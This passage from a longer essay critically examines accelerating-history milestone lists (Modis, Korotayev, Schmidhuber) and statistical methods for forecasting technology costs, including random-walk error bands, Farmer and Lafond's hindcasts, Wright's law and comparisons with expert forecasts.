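Korotayev (2024) later found that the same formula also describes a slowdown. In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, he fitted the rate of major events in the early universe to a constant divided by the time since the Big Bang, with an R-squared of 0.999996. He sees a perfect symmetry between this cosmic slowing and the acceleration on Earth. The cosmic slowing may well be physical, but the formula would also fit any list whose entries grow sparser in proportion to their distance from a fixed point, whether that point is the Big Bang or the near future. Modis's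 list has only two entries from before the Earth formed, and he treats those same billions of years as the beginning of an acceleration.

### Why the end date is always near

If r is one half, the time from the last milestone to the end date equals the last gap. (In general, it is r/(1 − r) times the last gap.) Modis's last gap, from 1950 to 1995, therefore gives an end date of 2040, and Panov's, from 1950 to 1991, gives 2032. The fits to the full lists gave fairly close dates, 2029 and 2027.

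The older milestones help almost nothing in estimating the end date. Moving that date by ten years changes the time between the Renaissance and that date by less than 2%, and the time since the Cambrian explosion by a few millionths of 1%. Only the last few milestones can help determine whether the end comes in 2029 or 2039, and their importance is the hardest to judge.

A historian working in 1900 would also have found an end date. The dates in the list below are real, but the milestones were deliberately chosen for this example to fit the pattern. The last two columns assume an end date of 1948, found by adding the last gap in the list to the date of the telephone.

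| Milestone | Date | Years to next milestone | Years left until 1948 | Gap as share of years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammurabi's law code | 1755 BC | 1,728 | 3,702 | 47% |
| Augustus becomes emperor | 27 BC | 986 | 1,974 | 50% |
| Song dynasty founded in China | 960 | 490 | 988 | 50% |
| Gutenberg's printing press | 1450 | 237 | 498 | 48% |
| Newton's *Principia* | 1687 | 117 | 261 | 45% |
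| First steam locomotive | 1804 | 72 | 144 | 50% |
| Telephone | 1876 | – | 72 | – |

The fit to this list has an R-squared of 0.999, the same as for Modis's list. If the pattern continued, further milestones would fall in 1912, 1930 and 1939, followed by infinitely many before 1948. A reader in 1900 who knew only the fit would have had as much reason to believe the 1948 date as Kurzweil's readers had to believe a date in the 2020s.

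People have calculated such dates for more than a century, and Korotayev lists several. In 1909, the American historian Henry Adams got 1921 from one calculation and 2025 from another. In 2001, the Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko got 1981 and interpreted the years since as a period of slowing. Panov's method, which differs from Korotayev's, gave 2004. Adams's second date shows that the method does not always give a date within the compiler's lifetime, but all four dates have passed without a singularity.

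### Do old events fade from the record?

If people who compile milestone lists share a tendency to include fewer events from the distant past, the cause may be how human memory works. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested this in 2006 in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, after finding an accelerating pattern of his own. He measured history in 80-year lifetimes before 2040. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 2⁹ lifetimes before that date, people invented the bow and arrow 2⁸ lifetimes before it, and agriculture began 2⁷ lifetimes before it. He kept halving the interval until he reached the personal computer and the World Wide Web, half a lifetime before 2040. He allowed each date an error of about 10%.

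Schmidhuber then gave reasons to distrust the list. He was born in 1963 and wanted to see 2040, so he might have picked patterns that suited him. Many historians agreed with Kurzweil, but they were all contemporaries and presumably shared a similar bias. A historian in 1525 could have noted the printing press around 1444, the European discovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years after that, and predicted that history would converge around 1540.

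His proposed explanation is that people and history books both give equal space to exponentially longer stretches of the past. The period from four to eight lifetimes ago gets about as much space as the period from two to four lifetimes ago, though it is twice as long. If a history has room for one great event in each such period, each event will be about half as long ago as the one before it. That makes r one half and Korotayev's constant 2, for which the fitted values were 2.05 and 1.89.

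This match does not prove that memory produced the pattern, since a real acceleration of the right kind would give the same numbers. The line is therefore not evidence for either explanation over the other, though one can believe without a milestone list that technology has changed faster in the last two centuries than in the Old Stone Age. Lists from earlier centuries would make a better test, because a memory effect should move the end date later with each generation of compilers, while a law of nature should keep it fixed. Modis's and Panov's lists date from within a few years of each other, so they cannot provide this test.

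Modis had already asked, in a 2012 chapter, whether there might be no acceleration at all on a large scale. An acquaintance had told him that Facebook belonged on his list of milestones because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison, or anyone a thousand years from now, would agree.

Modis has since responded to the memory argument in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He grants that it has some truth, but argues that the few most important milestones are likely to be remembered. He adds that his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, and that this period is too short for people to have forgotten anything so important. He also thinks recent milestones are unlikely to have gone unrecognised, since people saw the importance of the Internet and AI at once.

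A compiler can remember every major event and still lump the old ones together. Modis is probably right that no one has forgotten an event on the scale of the steam engine, but Modis's list combines events in its entry for 430 million years ago and puts the transistor and the Internet in separate entries. The quick recognition of the Internet is also weak evidence that later generations will rank it beside writing. And if the forecasts depend on six milestones since the Renaissance, the preceding millions or billions of years are no longer evidence for them.

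### How the forecasts turned out

Modis has never believed in Kurzweil's Singularity, and he has used his milestones to argue against it. His method begins with a definition: the importance of a milestone equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumes that all his milestones are equally important, which gives

added complexity = constant/gap.

Finally, he plots each milestone's added complexity against its place in the sequence instead of its calendar year, and fits two curves. One is an exponential, in which each milestone adds about 2.1 times as much complexity as the last. The other is a bell-shaped curve, the slope of an S-curve, in which added complexity peaks and then declines.

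The name "exponential" is misleading here because gaps that shrink by a constant factor follow a hyperbola in calendar time. Modis's exponential fit in 2002 gave future gaps of 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years, and so on, adding up to about 25 years. He calculated that turning points on the scale of the Internet would be five days apart by 2025. He thought this absurd and preferred the bell curve, which also fitted somewhat better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30% for the exponential. Statisticians would not normally reject either curve at those levels.

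In his later account, Modis says that the two curves fit about equally well except at the most recent point, the 45-year gap between the DNA and transistor milestone and the Internet. The exponential curve predicted a gap of about 29 years, which would have put a milestone around 1979. Kurzweil's own graph has the personal computer at about that time. If Modis had included it, the last gap would have split into two shorter ones, and most of the evidence for a slowdown would have disappeared.

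The peak of the bell curve is just as sensitive to the choice of list. Modis estimated a peak around 1990 from his own milestones and about 1860 from 13 events chosen by Richard Coren. He considered this exceptionally good agreement given how coarse Coren's list was, though he also called it fortuitous.

Nearly two decades later, Modis checked the forecasts in an update also called *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. He noted that the exponential had implied "cosmic" milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. His next paper, published in 2022, counted five missing milestones by 2021. He still held to the bell curve, which put the next milestone around 2033. The 2002 paper had put it in 2038 because it counted the same 38 years from 2000 instead of from the Internet milestone in 1995. Korotayev doesn't take his own formula literally, but if we do, it does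 little better than the exponential. Starting from 1995, it implies further milestones around 2012, 2020 and 2024, and then at ever shorter intervals.

These failures count against the hyperbola, but less decisively than Modis suggests, because he both made the forecast and judged the outcome, with no rule set in advance for what would qualify as a milestone. Someone defending the hyperbola could propose CRISPR gene editing for 2012, mRNA vaccines for 2020 and generative AI for 2024, and nobody could prove those choices wrong. The forecast becomes hard to defend only where the predicted gaps between milestones shrink to weeks or days, since no one claims to have seen an Internet-sized change every week.

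In the 2025 paper, Modis now treats the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet and the printing press. It came ten years before the date predicted by the bell curve and fourteen years after the date predicted by the exponential. He also dropped the cosmic and biological events, leaving 14 milestones in human history, from the domestication of fire to AI. The new fit puts the next milestone between 2050 and 2052, and it may be a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing.

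The sources for the new list are weaker than those for the old one. The 128 dates come mainly from Sagan's calendar, Boyer's milestones, a list by Modis and a colleague, and 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which Modis checked and edited. He also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates. Four scientists, two of them laureates, looked at his list, and each suggested one or two additions. Modis takes this as tacit approval, but the scientists saw his finished list first, so their views were not independent.

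ChatGPT isn't an independent source either. It learned from existing writing, very probably including popular histories and timelines of this kind, so its answers are likely to repeat the conventional selection of milestones. This matters because Modis classes a milestone as "major" if it appears at least twice in the combined data. He found that the major milestones alone gave nearly the same forecast as all 128 dates, but this is a weak test because he drew both sets from the same lists.

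The assumption of equal importance matters even more. No one has measured the complexity that fire or the Internet added to human life, so in practice a milestone's "complexity" is just the inverse of the time until the next one. In the new list, about 433,000 years separate fire from the next milestone, the emergence of *Homo sapiens* and spoken language, while 28 years separate the Internet from AI. By this measure, the Internet added some 15,000 times as much complexity as fire. If AI had arrived in 2033, as Modis had forecast, the Internet's figure would be about a quarter lower, even though the Internet itself would be the same.

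Modis has become more cautious about assuming that milestones are equally important. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), he calls this assumption "necessarily a simplification", but defends it by arguing that each milestone reshaped everything that followed. He describes the whole approach as a heuristic indicator, not a precise measure, but still uses it to suggest that societal complexity is at or near its historical peak.

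The milestones do not show a peak yet. In the 2025 list, the last three gaps are 55, 44 and 28 years, so by Modis's measure the pace was still rising at the latest point he could calculate. The predicted decline comes from the bell-shaped curve he chose to fit, which has to turn down somewhere. Even if the next milestone arrives between 2050 and 2052, as the curve predicts, it will not show whether the pace has peaked, because the gap would be 27 to 29 years, almost the same as the last one. The curve does not predict a clearly longer gap until the milestone after that, which it places between 2085 and 2092.

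## How is a trend fitted, and how fast does the forecast error grow?

A milestone forecast such as Modis's can go untested for decades, but a price series gains a point every year, in a unit that other people can check. A forecaster can therefore fit a trend to only the earlier prices and measure how far its forecast misses the later ones. Whether that error would have been surprising depends on how the forecaster fitted the trend.

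### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

Most forecasts of this kind start from a generalised Moore's law, the hypothesis that each technology's cost falls exponentially at its own rate. Let y be the natural logarithm of cost, and let μ, the drift, be the average change in y per year. A drift of −0.10 means that cost falls by about 9.5% a year. Real costs never follow the trend exactly, so the forecaster also needs an assumption about how they deviate from it.

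The traditional choice is a regression of log cost on time:

y(t) = y₀ + μt + e(t),

where e(t) is a new, independent error each year. A shock in one year has no effect on the next, when cost is expected to be back near the line. The alternative is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t).

Here each year's cost starts from the previous year's cost, so after t years

y(t) = y₀ + μt + n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t).

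The underlying line is the same, but every past shock is still present in today's cost.

Solar panel prices show how forecasts from a regression line and a random walk can differ. According to Gapminder's *Solar panel price trend* (2023), a table in constant 2021 dollars, a watt of solar module cost $31.88 in 1980 and $4.11 in 2004. The price then rose to $4.56 in 2007. A regression line through the 1980–2007 prices has an R-squared of 0.94 and gives $3.31 for 2008, which implies that the recent rise would be reversed within a year. A random walk starts from $4.56, subtracts one year's average decline, and gives $4.24. The actual price in 2008 was $4.15.

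Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), the most thorough test of such forecasts, found that the random walk was the more accurate of the two models on average, especially a few years ahead. The usual way to choose between the models is to examine each series on its own. Nau's *Notes on the random walk model* recommends looking at the changes from one period to the next. If they look like independent draws from one distribution, a random walk is a good candidate. But many cost series have only 15 or 20 yearly points, too few for formal tests to tell the models apart, so Farmer and Lafond judged the models by their forecasts.

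The two models also give very different error bands. In a regression, the scatter of past points around the line sets the width of the band, which hardly widens at longer horizons. In a random walk, each future year adds another shock, so the band keeps widening. If costs follow a random walk, the scatter used in the regression is also too small, because the line's slope is fitted partly to random movements in past costs.

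The economists Nelson and Kang measured this effect on random walks with no drift in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*. Regressing such a series on time gives an R-squared of around 0.44, however long the series is. The residuals, or deviations from the fitted line, show only about 14% as much variation as the original series. The two figures differ in what they count as variation, since R-squared uses variation around the sample's own average, while the 14% figure also includes how far that average has moved from the starting point. Conventional tests also tend to find a trend where none exists.

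Coal prices are a real example. Adjusted for inflation, they have varied by a factor of about three over 150 years without a long-term trend, and Farmer and Lafond report that the record is consistent with a random walk without drift. A line fitted to a few decades of this data could easily have shown a "significant" rise or fall.

### Why unrelated trends look related

Accumulating shocks cause a second problem when a forecaster compares two technologies. Suppose two series are random walks with drifts *a* and *b*. After *t* years, the first has moved by about *a* × *t* and the second by about *b* × *t*, while the accumulated shocks in each have grown only in proportion to √*t*. In a long enough sample, the trends are much larger than the shocks, and the first series looks like *a*/*b* times the second even though the two are independent.

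*Spurious Regressions and Cointegration* (Whelan, 2011) simulated many such pairs, each 500 steps long, with drifts of 0.2 and 0.1. The estimated slope averaged 2, the ratio of the drifts. The t-statistic averaged 233, and researchers usually call anything above about 2 significant. *Spurious Regression illustrated* (R-bloggers, 2012) found an R-squared of 0.78 for a single simulated pair of independent random walks.

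Whelan adds that the problem also affects series whose shocks fade, as long as both have trends. It can occur even without drift. Giles (2015), in *Illustrating spurious regressions*, summarises a proof that for unrelated random walks without drift, the t-statistic grows without limit as the sample gets longer, while R-squared never settles at zero. Collecting more years of data therefore makes the false relationship look more certain. The statistician Udny Yule wrote about "nonsense correlations" between time series as early as 1926.

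Kurzweil's charts of computing, memory, storage and DNA sequencing all rise steeply, so any two of them would be highly correlated even if neither technology had helped the other. A more informative test would be whether computing and sequencing improved unusually fast in the same years. Whelan describes another test, which checks whether some combination of the two series stays within stable bounds instead of drifting. Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production, needs the same care because both variables usually trend.

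### A formula for the error

The random walk makes it possible to calculate how large a forecast error should be. Suppose a forecaster has m yearly changes in log cost and wants to look h years ahead. The estimated drift is the average of those changes, which is simply

(last log cost − first log cost)/m.

The slope depends only on the first and last points, so an unusual value in either year can distort it badly. The points in between help to estimate the volatility K, the standard deviation of the yearly changes.

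The forecast is the latest log cost plus h times the estimated drift. Its error has two parts:

error = h × (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of h future shocks.

The variances of independent shocks add, so h shocks, each with variance K², contribute hK². The estimated drift is an average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecaster multiplies the drift by h, which multiplies its variance by h² and gives h²K²/m. The total variance of the forecast error is therefore K²(h + h²/m).

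Farmer and Lafond divide each error by the technology's estimated volatility, which lets them pool milk with microchips. Because the estimate of K is itself uncertain, the expected square of this ratio is somewhat larger:

normalised mean squared error = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m).

With five yearly changes (m = 5), the factor in front is 2, and the whole expression is 2.4 one year ahead, 20 at five years, 60 at ten and 200 at twenty. The typical error is the square root of this, so it rises from about 1.5 times the yearly volatility at one year to about 14 times at twenty. With 37 yearly changes, the factor in front falls from 2 to 1.06, and the twenty-year value from 200 to about 33.

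Future shocks and the error in the slope contribute equally when h = m, that is, when the forecast covers as many years as the past data. At shorter horizons, most of the error comes from future shocks, which no amount of past data would remove. At longer horizons, most of it comes from the slope, and the typical error grows almost in proportion to h instead of its square root. Extending a ten-year trend by forty years is therefore risky even if the trend never changes.

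### The hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts, which are forecasts made from data up to a past date and then compared with what happened. Most of their data came from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. They began with 66 technologies in chemistry, energy, computer hardware, genomics, consumer durables and food, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

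For each technology, they estimated the drift and volatility from six consecutive yearly costs, which give five changes. They then forecast the cost in every later year on record, moved the starting point forward one year, and repeated this until the data ran out. This produced 8,212 hindcasts. They based their main results on the 6,391 that looked no more than twenty years ahead.

The errors grew with the horizon in almost exactly the way the formula predicts, but they were larger than it allows. The formula for independent shocks put the mean squared error too low by about a factor of two. Farmer and Lafond attribute the gap to autocorrelation, the tendency of an unusually good year to follow another good year. In their extended model, the yearly change is

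μ + v(t) + θv(t−1),

so a fraction θ of last year's shock carries over into this year's change. Setting θ to 0.63 for every technology brought the predicted errors into line with the observed ones. It implies a correlation of 0.45 between the changes in successive years. Shocks then reinforce one another, and over long horizons the mean squared error almost doubles.

With θ at 0.63, the pooled errors also followed the predicted distribution, a Student t, which has fatter tails than the bell curve when m is small. Because overlapping hindcasts share data and are far from independent, Farmer and Lafond simulated 10,000 artificial versions of their dataset to see how closely the errors should match if the model were right. The real errors passed this test with θ at 0.63 but failed it at 0.25, roughly the average of their estimates from the individual series.

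That discrepancy weakens the result somewhat. Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it reproduced the size of the errors, so the match is partly built in. Still, a single value fit twenty different horizons, which it could easily have failed to do. But θ may also be compensating for other faults in the model, such as changes in the underlying drift, which would also enlarge the errors. Farmer and Lafond doubt that θ is the same for every technology, and they point out that yearly averages can show autocorrelation even when the underlying process has none.

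Their test of longer records gives some support to long-run curves. When they estimated the drift from sixteen yearly changes instead of four, the forecast errors shrank about as much as they would if the drift were constant. So the older data were useful. Some trends did break, but too rarely or too slightly to spoil the forecasts overall. More than eleven years ahead, progress seemed slightly slower than forecast, though few series are long enough to show this.

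### The transistor

Farmer and Lafond's record for the transistor has 38 yearly costs, and therefore 37 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24. Over ten years the expected change in log cost is −5, so the median forecast is a fall of e⁵, or about 150-fold. If we ignore autocorrelation, the standard error is

0.24 × √(10 + 100/37) = 0.86.

A 95% band extends about 2.03 standard errors either way, which is 1.74 in logarithms, or a factor of 5.7, so the forecast is that a transistor will become 26 to 840 times cheaper.

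The table below repeats the calculation for other horizons. The last three columns show the factor by which the 95% band extends above and below the central forecast. The regression column applies when a forecaster fits a straight line to a cost that actually follows a random walk with the transistor's volatility.

| Years ahead | Median fall in cost | Regression on time | Random walk | Random walk, θ = 0.63 |
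|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 150-fold | 2.4 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 2.5 | 15 | 39 |
| 40 | 490 million-fold | 2.9 | 85 | 430 |

The regression's error band is too wide for a one-year forecast because the forecast starts from the fitted line rather than the current cost. By twenty years, the band is too narrow by a factor of six, or about sixteen after allowing for autocorrelation.

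These bands help to judge Kurzweil's 2005 doubling rate, which would have overstated the gain in computing per dollar about 23-fold by 2023. For an eighteen-year forecast, the transistor figures give a band of about 12-fold in either direction without autocorrelation and about 30-fold with it. If computing per dollar is about as volatile as transistor cost, a 23-fold error is large but not extraordinary.

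At a drift of −0.50, a factor of 5.7 equals three and a half years of average progress. The factor of 430 at forty years, the time from Kurzweil's 2005 book to 2045, equals about twelve years in either direction. So even if the trend held throughout, chance alone could make a given amount of computing affordable about a decade earlier or later than forecast.

The transistor is also an unusually steady case. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that volatility rises with the speed of improvement, roughly as

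K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (rate of improvement).

For a technology improving as fast as the transistor, this gives a volatility of 0.40 instead of 0.24. Memory chips have a drift of −0.45 and a volatility of 0.38, which widens the ten-year band to a factor of 16 in either direction, even without autocorrelation. DNA sequencing has a drift of −0.84, a volatility of 0.83 and only 13 yearly data points, so its band is a factor of about 2,500 in either direction. The median forecast is a 4,400-fold fall in sequencing cost over ten years, but the band includes a fall of less than half.

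Farmer and Lafond know of no reason to have expected this pattern. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations. The relation has an R-squared of 0.87, but much of that comes from five fast-improving technologies at one end of the graph.

When a technology improves quickly, its future cost is harder to predict, but the date it will reach a given cost isn't necessarily harder to predict, because the same error in cost amounts to less time. For solar modules, with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, the ten-year forecast band is only a factor of 3 in either direction, but that equals eleven years of progress, compared with three and a half years for the transistor's band.

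### The solar forecast for 2030

Along with the hindcasts, Farmer and Lafond published one forecast of future costs, for solar modules. Modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the drift and volatility above come from 33 yearly changes in cost. With θ at 0.63, the median forecast for 2030 is about $0.15 per watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95% band from $0.02 to $1.13. They put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%.

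For the first eight years, prices fell a little faster than the median forecast. In Gapminder's table they dropped from $0.73 in 2013 to $0.27 in 2021, a 2.8-fold fall, where the forecast implied 2.2-fold. (The table's 2013 price is lower than Farmer and Lafond's because it comes from another series. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) explains that the long record combines three sources and uses prices for modules sold in Europe from 2010 onward.)

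The forecast's median for 2026 is $0.22 per watt in 2013 dollars, and its accuracy depends on where one buys the panels. In November, pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock* (2026) reported a benchmark of $0.106 per watt for modules leaving China. If general prices have risen about 40% since 2013, that is just under $0.08 in 2013 dollars. The forecast gave roughly a one-in-ten chance of a price that low by now, and the price is already about half the median for 2030.

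European buyers paid about $0.128 in September, or $0.09 in 2013 dollars, according to PV Tech's *European PV module prices inch downwards in September* (2026). In the United States, where anti-dumping duties and rules on foreign components have raised prices, pv magazine's *US solar module prices face upward pressure* (2026) gives a median of $0.28 early in the year, or about $0.20 in 2013 dollars, which is close to the forecast. All three prices lie well inside the 95% band, but the band for 2026 runs from $0.04 to $1.20, so few plausible prices would fall outside it.

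Part of the recent fall may not reflect cheaper production. An industry roadmap quoted by Human Progress attributes the steep drops of 2023 and 2024 to overcapacity and intense competition, and puts prices at about $0.09 at the end of 2025, slightly higher than a year earlier. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* (2026) also describes prices as stable into early 2026, while the Chinese industry association planned to cut production. If manufacturers have been selling below a sustainable price, some of the fall will reverse. A random walk can't account for such a reversal because it treats every shock as permanent.

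The method would have done much worse in 2007. From 1980 to 2007, the volatility of the Gapminder series was about 0.075, half of what Farmer and Lafond found using data up to 2013. A random walk with θ at 0.63 would have given a median of $2.96 for 2013, in 2021 dollars, and a 95% band from $1.70 to $5.15. The table's price for 2013 is $0.73, and even Farmer and Lafond's own figure is only about $0.95 in 2021 dollars. The regression line had a lower central forecast, $2.36, but the bottom of its band was also $1.70. Nearly three decades of fairly smooth decline had made the series look more predictable than it was. The forecast from data up to 2013 had a band wide enough to include the next collapse in prices largely because those data already included a collapse.

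### Milk, missing failures and changing televisions

Most of Farmer and Lafond's 8,212 hindcasts come from a few long series, because a series with T yearly points yields (T − 6)(T − 5)/2 hindcasts. Milk in the United States, with 79 points, accounts for 2,701, a third of the total. The hindcasts are therefore less varied than their number suggests. Farmer and Lafond found that giving each technology equal weight did not change the results qualitatively, which answers this concern for short horizons.

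The hindcasts can't help much at long horizons. Only nine of the 53 series are long enough to test a forecast twenty years ahead. Of the 1,821 hindcasts that extend further, 1,431 are for milk, and beyond 34 years milk is the only technology left. Farmer and Lafond report that including all horizons up to 73 years made no significant difference, but for a 40-year forecast like Kurzweil's, from 2005 to 2045, the only evidence comes from milk, whose cost fell by about 2% a year. They also note that computing appears to have improved faster than exponentially over very long periods, so a constant drift may be a reasonable approximation only for spans of fifty years or less.

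Fast-improving technologies are scarce in the data as well. Of the 53 series, 39 are classed as chemicals, a group that includes metals. Many of these stop in the early 1970s because they come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. Only transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing improved by more than about 12% a year. Together they account for about one in six of the hindcasts of up to twenty years.

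The 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped include crude oil, gasoline, corn, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose at a logarithmic rate of 0.13 a year. Dropping them makes sense in a study of improving technologies, but it relied on hindsight. Farmer and Lafond tested for improvement using each technology's complete record, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. A forecaster who had seen six years of falling nuclear costs would not have known to exclude nuclear electricity. The error bars therefore apply to technologies already known to improve and are probably too optimistic for a new one.

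Farmer and Lafond selected data mainly by availability, which may bias the sample further, because a technology that nobody managed to sell rarely has decades of published prices. When they removed half of the 53 technologies at random, the errors still grew with the horizon in the same way. This shows that the result does not depend on a few technologies in the sample, but it is little evidence about those that never entered the database.

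Some of the units are also questionable. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is much the same product in 1960 and 2010, though power stations have had to become cleaner and safer, which has added to their costs, whereas a television is a different product every decade. The data also mix production costs with selling prices, which can move apart, as they may have done for solar panels. Farmer and Lafond think better units would probably make the forecasts more accurate. That is likely if the faults in the units are random from year to year, but steady improvement in quality biases the slope itself. If the price of a television falls by 7% a year while the picture keeps improving, the series understates progress every year, and a longer record will not correct the bias.

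More recent work has applied the same approach to other kinds of curve. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this work at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking, covering cost trends, experience curves, the spread of technologies and networks of patents. *How Well Do Experience Curves Predict Technological Progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2018) derived error bars for experience curves and found that they worked reasonably well for 51 products and technologies.

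A random walk with drift has no ceiling or floor. This matters little when forecasting costs over twenty years, but a lot when forecasting how much people will use a technology. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, therefore made forecasts with error bars for technologies that spread along an S-curve. Their median forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 85 petawatt-hours a year, with a 90% band of 18 to 290. The median is similar to all the useful energy people consume today.

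## Do production figures or experts forecast better than time alone?

A random walk with drift forecasts cost from past costs and the calendar alone. Forecasters can often also find out how many panels or chips factories have made, or ask the engineers who design them. Production figures have improved forecasts only slightly in hindcasts, and experts on energy technologies have mostly done worse than the formulas.

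### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an engineer who later headed American aircraft production during the Second World War, found that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time the number built doubled. Wright's law, or the experience curve, applies the same rule to any product:

C = A × Z^(−b)

C is the cost of one unit, Z is cumulative production (the number of units ever made), A is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how fast cost falls. Each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so if b is 0.32, cost falls by 20%.

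Suppose a factory has built 1,000 aeroplanes and the most recent one cost $100,000. With b at 0.32, an aeroplane will cost $80,000 when the factory has built 2,000, $64,000 at 4,000 and $51,200 at 8,000. If the factory builds 1,000 a year, the first reduction takes one year, the second two and the third four. For cost to fall by 20% every year, cumulative production has to double every year.

### Why time and production give the same curve

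Many industries do grow at a roughly constant percentage rate. Devendra Sahal, who studied technological innovation, pointed out in 1979 what follows from this. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate r, then Z = Z₀ × e^(rt), and Wright's law becomes

C = A × Z₀^(−b) × e^(−brt).

This is a generalised Moore's law in which log cost falls by br each year. The same costs then form a straight line both against time on a semi-log plot and against cumulative production on a log-log plot, so neither line is evidence against the other.

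Solar modules fit Sahal's formula closely. In the record of 41 yearly prices that Lafond and colleagues used to test experience curves, b is 0.380 and r is 0.318. The product of b and r is 0.121, and the average yearly fall in log price, measured directly, is also 0.121.

Even erratic production gives a fairly smooth experience curve, because one bad year changes cumulative production very little. If production grows at an average logarithmic rate g with volatility σ, the yearly changes in log cumulative production have a variance of roughly σ² × tanh(g/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. When production grows by about 10% a year, cumulative production is less than a quarter as volatile as production itself, which makes it hard to distinguish from time as a predictor.

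The two laws give different forecasts when production growth changes. At the solar rates above, both imply that prices fall by 70% in ten years. If factories instead made the same number of modules every year, Wright's law would imply a fall of a little over 40% in the first decade and about 20% in the second, while a generalised Moore's law would still imply 70% in each. If production growth sped up, Wright's law would imply a faster fall in price, but the forecast from time alone would not change.

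### A near tie

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used hindcasts to compare six formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. One formula used time, one used cumulative production, and one used cumulative production a year earlier. A fourth used annual production, which should matter most if savings come from running bigger factories. The other two combined cumulative production with either time or annual production.

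Wright's law forecast best, but time alone did almost as well. The errors from using time alone grew somewhat faster with the forecast horizon, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Annual production did worse than the others at short horizons. The formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. With only a few years of data, a regression can't separate the fall in cost due to time from the fall due to cumulative production.

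Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Nagy and colleagues also used time alone to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar systems, based on data ending in 2009. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two either way, and 2 cents in 2030, with a typical error of about a factor of five.

Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison with the method Farmer and Lafond had developed for the random walk. They used 51 of the same 53 technologies, leaving out DNA sequencing, which had no production figures, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown. Wright's law was again only slightly more accurate, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. When one formula missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

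Sahal's argument explains most of this, because production grew roughly exponentially for nearly every technology in both datasets, which left little room for the formulas' forecasts to differ. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing between the formulas would require technologies with a different production history.

The hindcasts also overstate how well Wright's law forecasts, because they used the actual production figures for the later years. A forecaster at the time would have had to predict production too, and decide whether to count one company's, one country's or the world's. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for making hydrogen from water, shows that different reasonable choices can lead to substantially different cost forecasts even with the same learning rate.

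Rockets are a useful case because their production history has been so uneven. *From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) analysed 4,405 launches from 1960 to 2025. The average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit fell from about $87,000 to $3,900 in 2024 dollars, or by 21% for each doubling of cumulative payload. Wright's law fitted the data slightly better than time alone, with an R-squared of 0.79 against 0.74. But the cost barely moved between the end of the Apollo programme and the early 1990s, even though cumulative payload kept rising. Neither cumulative payload nor time explains this plateau. The fall per doubling also changed, from 17% during the Cold War to 44% afterwards.

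Terzi and Nicoli then tested forecasts made from data up to 2015. The most accurate version assumed that payload would grow at its average rate over the previous 30 years, and it stayed within its margin of error until 2023. They still concluded that the method tends to underestimate the fall in cost. Annual payload grew by 4% a year from 2000 to 2019 and by 31% a year from 2020. Someone using Wright's law in 2015 would have needed to foresee that jump, which nothing in the earlier payload figures suggested.

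### What experts add

Experts know about factories under construction, prototypes in the laboratory and subsidies under discussion, which could help them foresee such jumps and do not appear in a price series. But Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of past expert forecasts have found many of them inaccurate and seriously overconfident, with actual values too often outside the ranges the experts had given.

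Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared expert forecasts with those from four statistical methods based on either time or deployment. The expert forecasts came from elicitations, which are structured surveys that ask specialists for a best estimate and a range of likely costs. The researchers made forecasts from various past years, at most ten years ahead, and compared them with costs in 2019. The study covered six technologies, which CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a summary from the European Commission's research service, lists as nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser.

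The statistical methods forecast costs better than the experts did. Their 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer for five of the six technologies. But the medians from both kinds of forecast were too high for five of the six, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a release from the Italian climate research centre CMCC.

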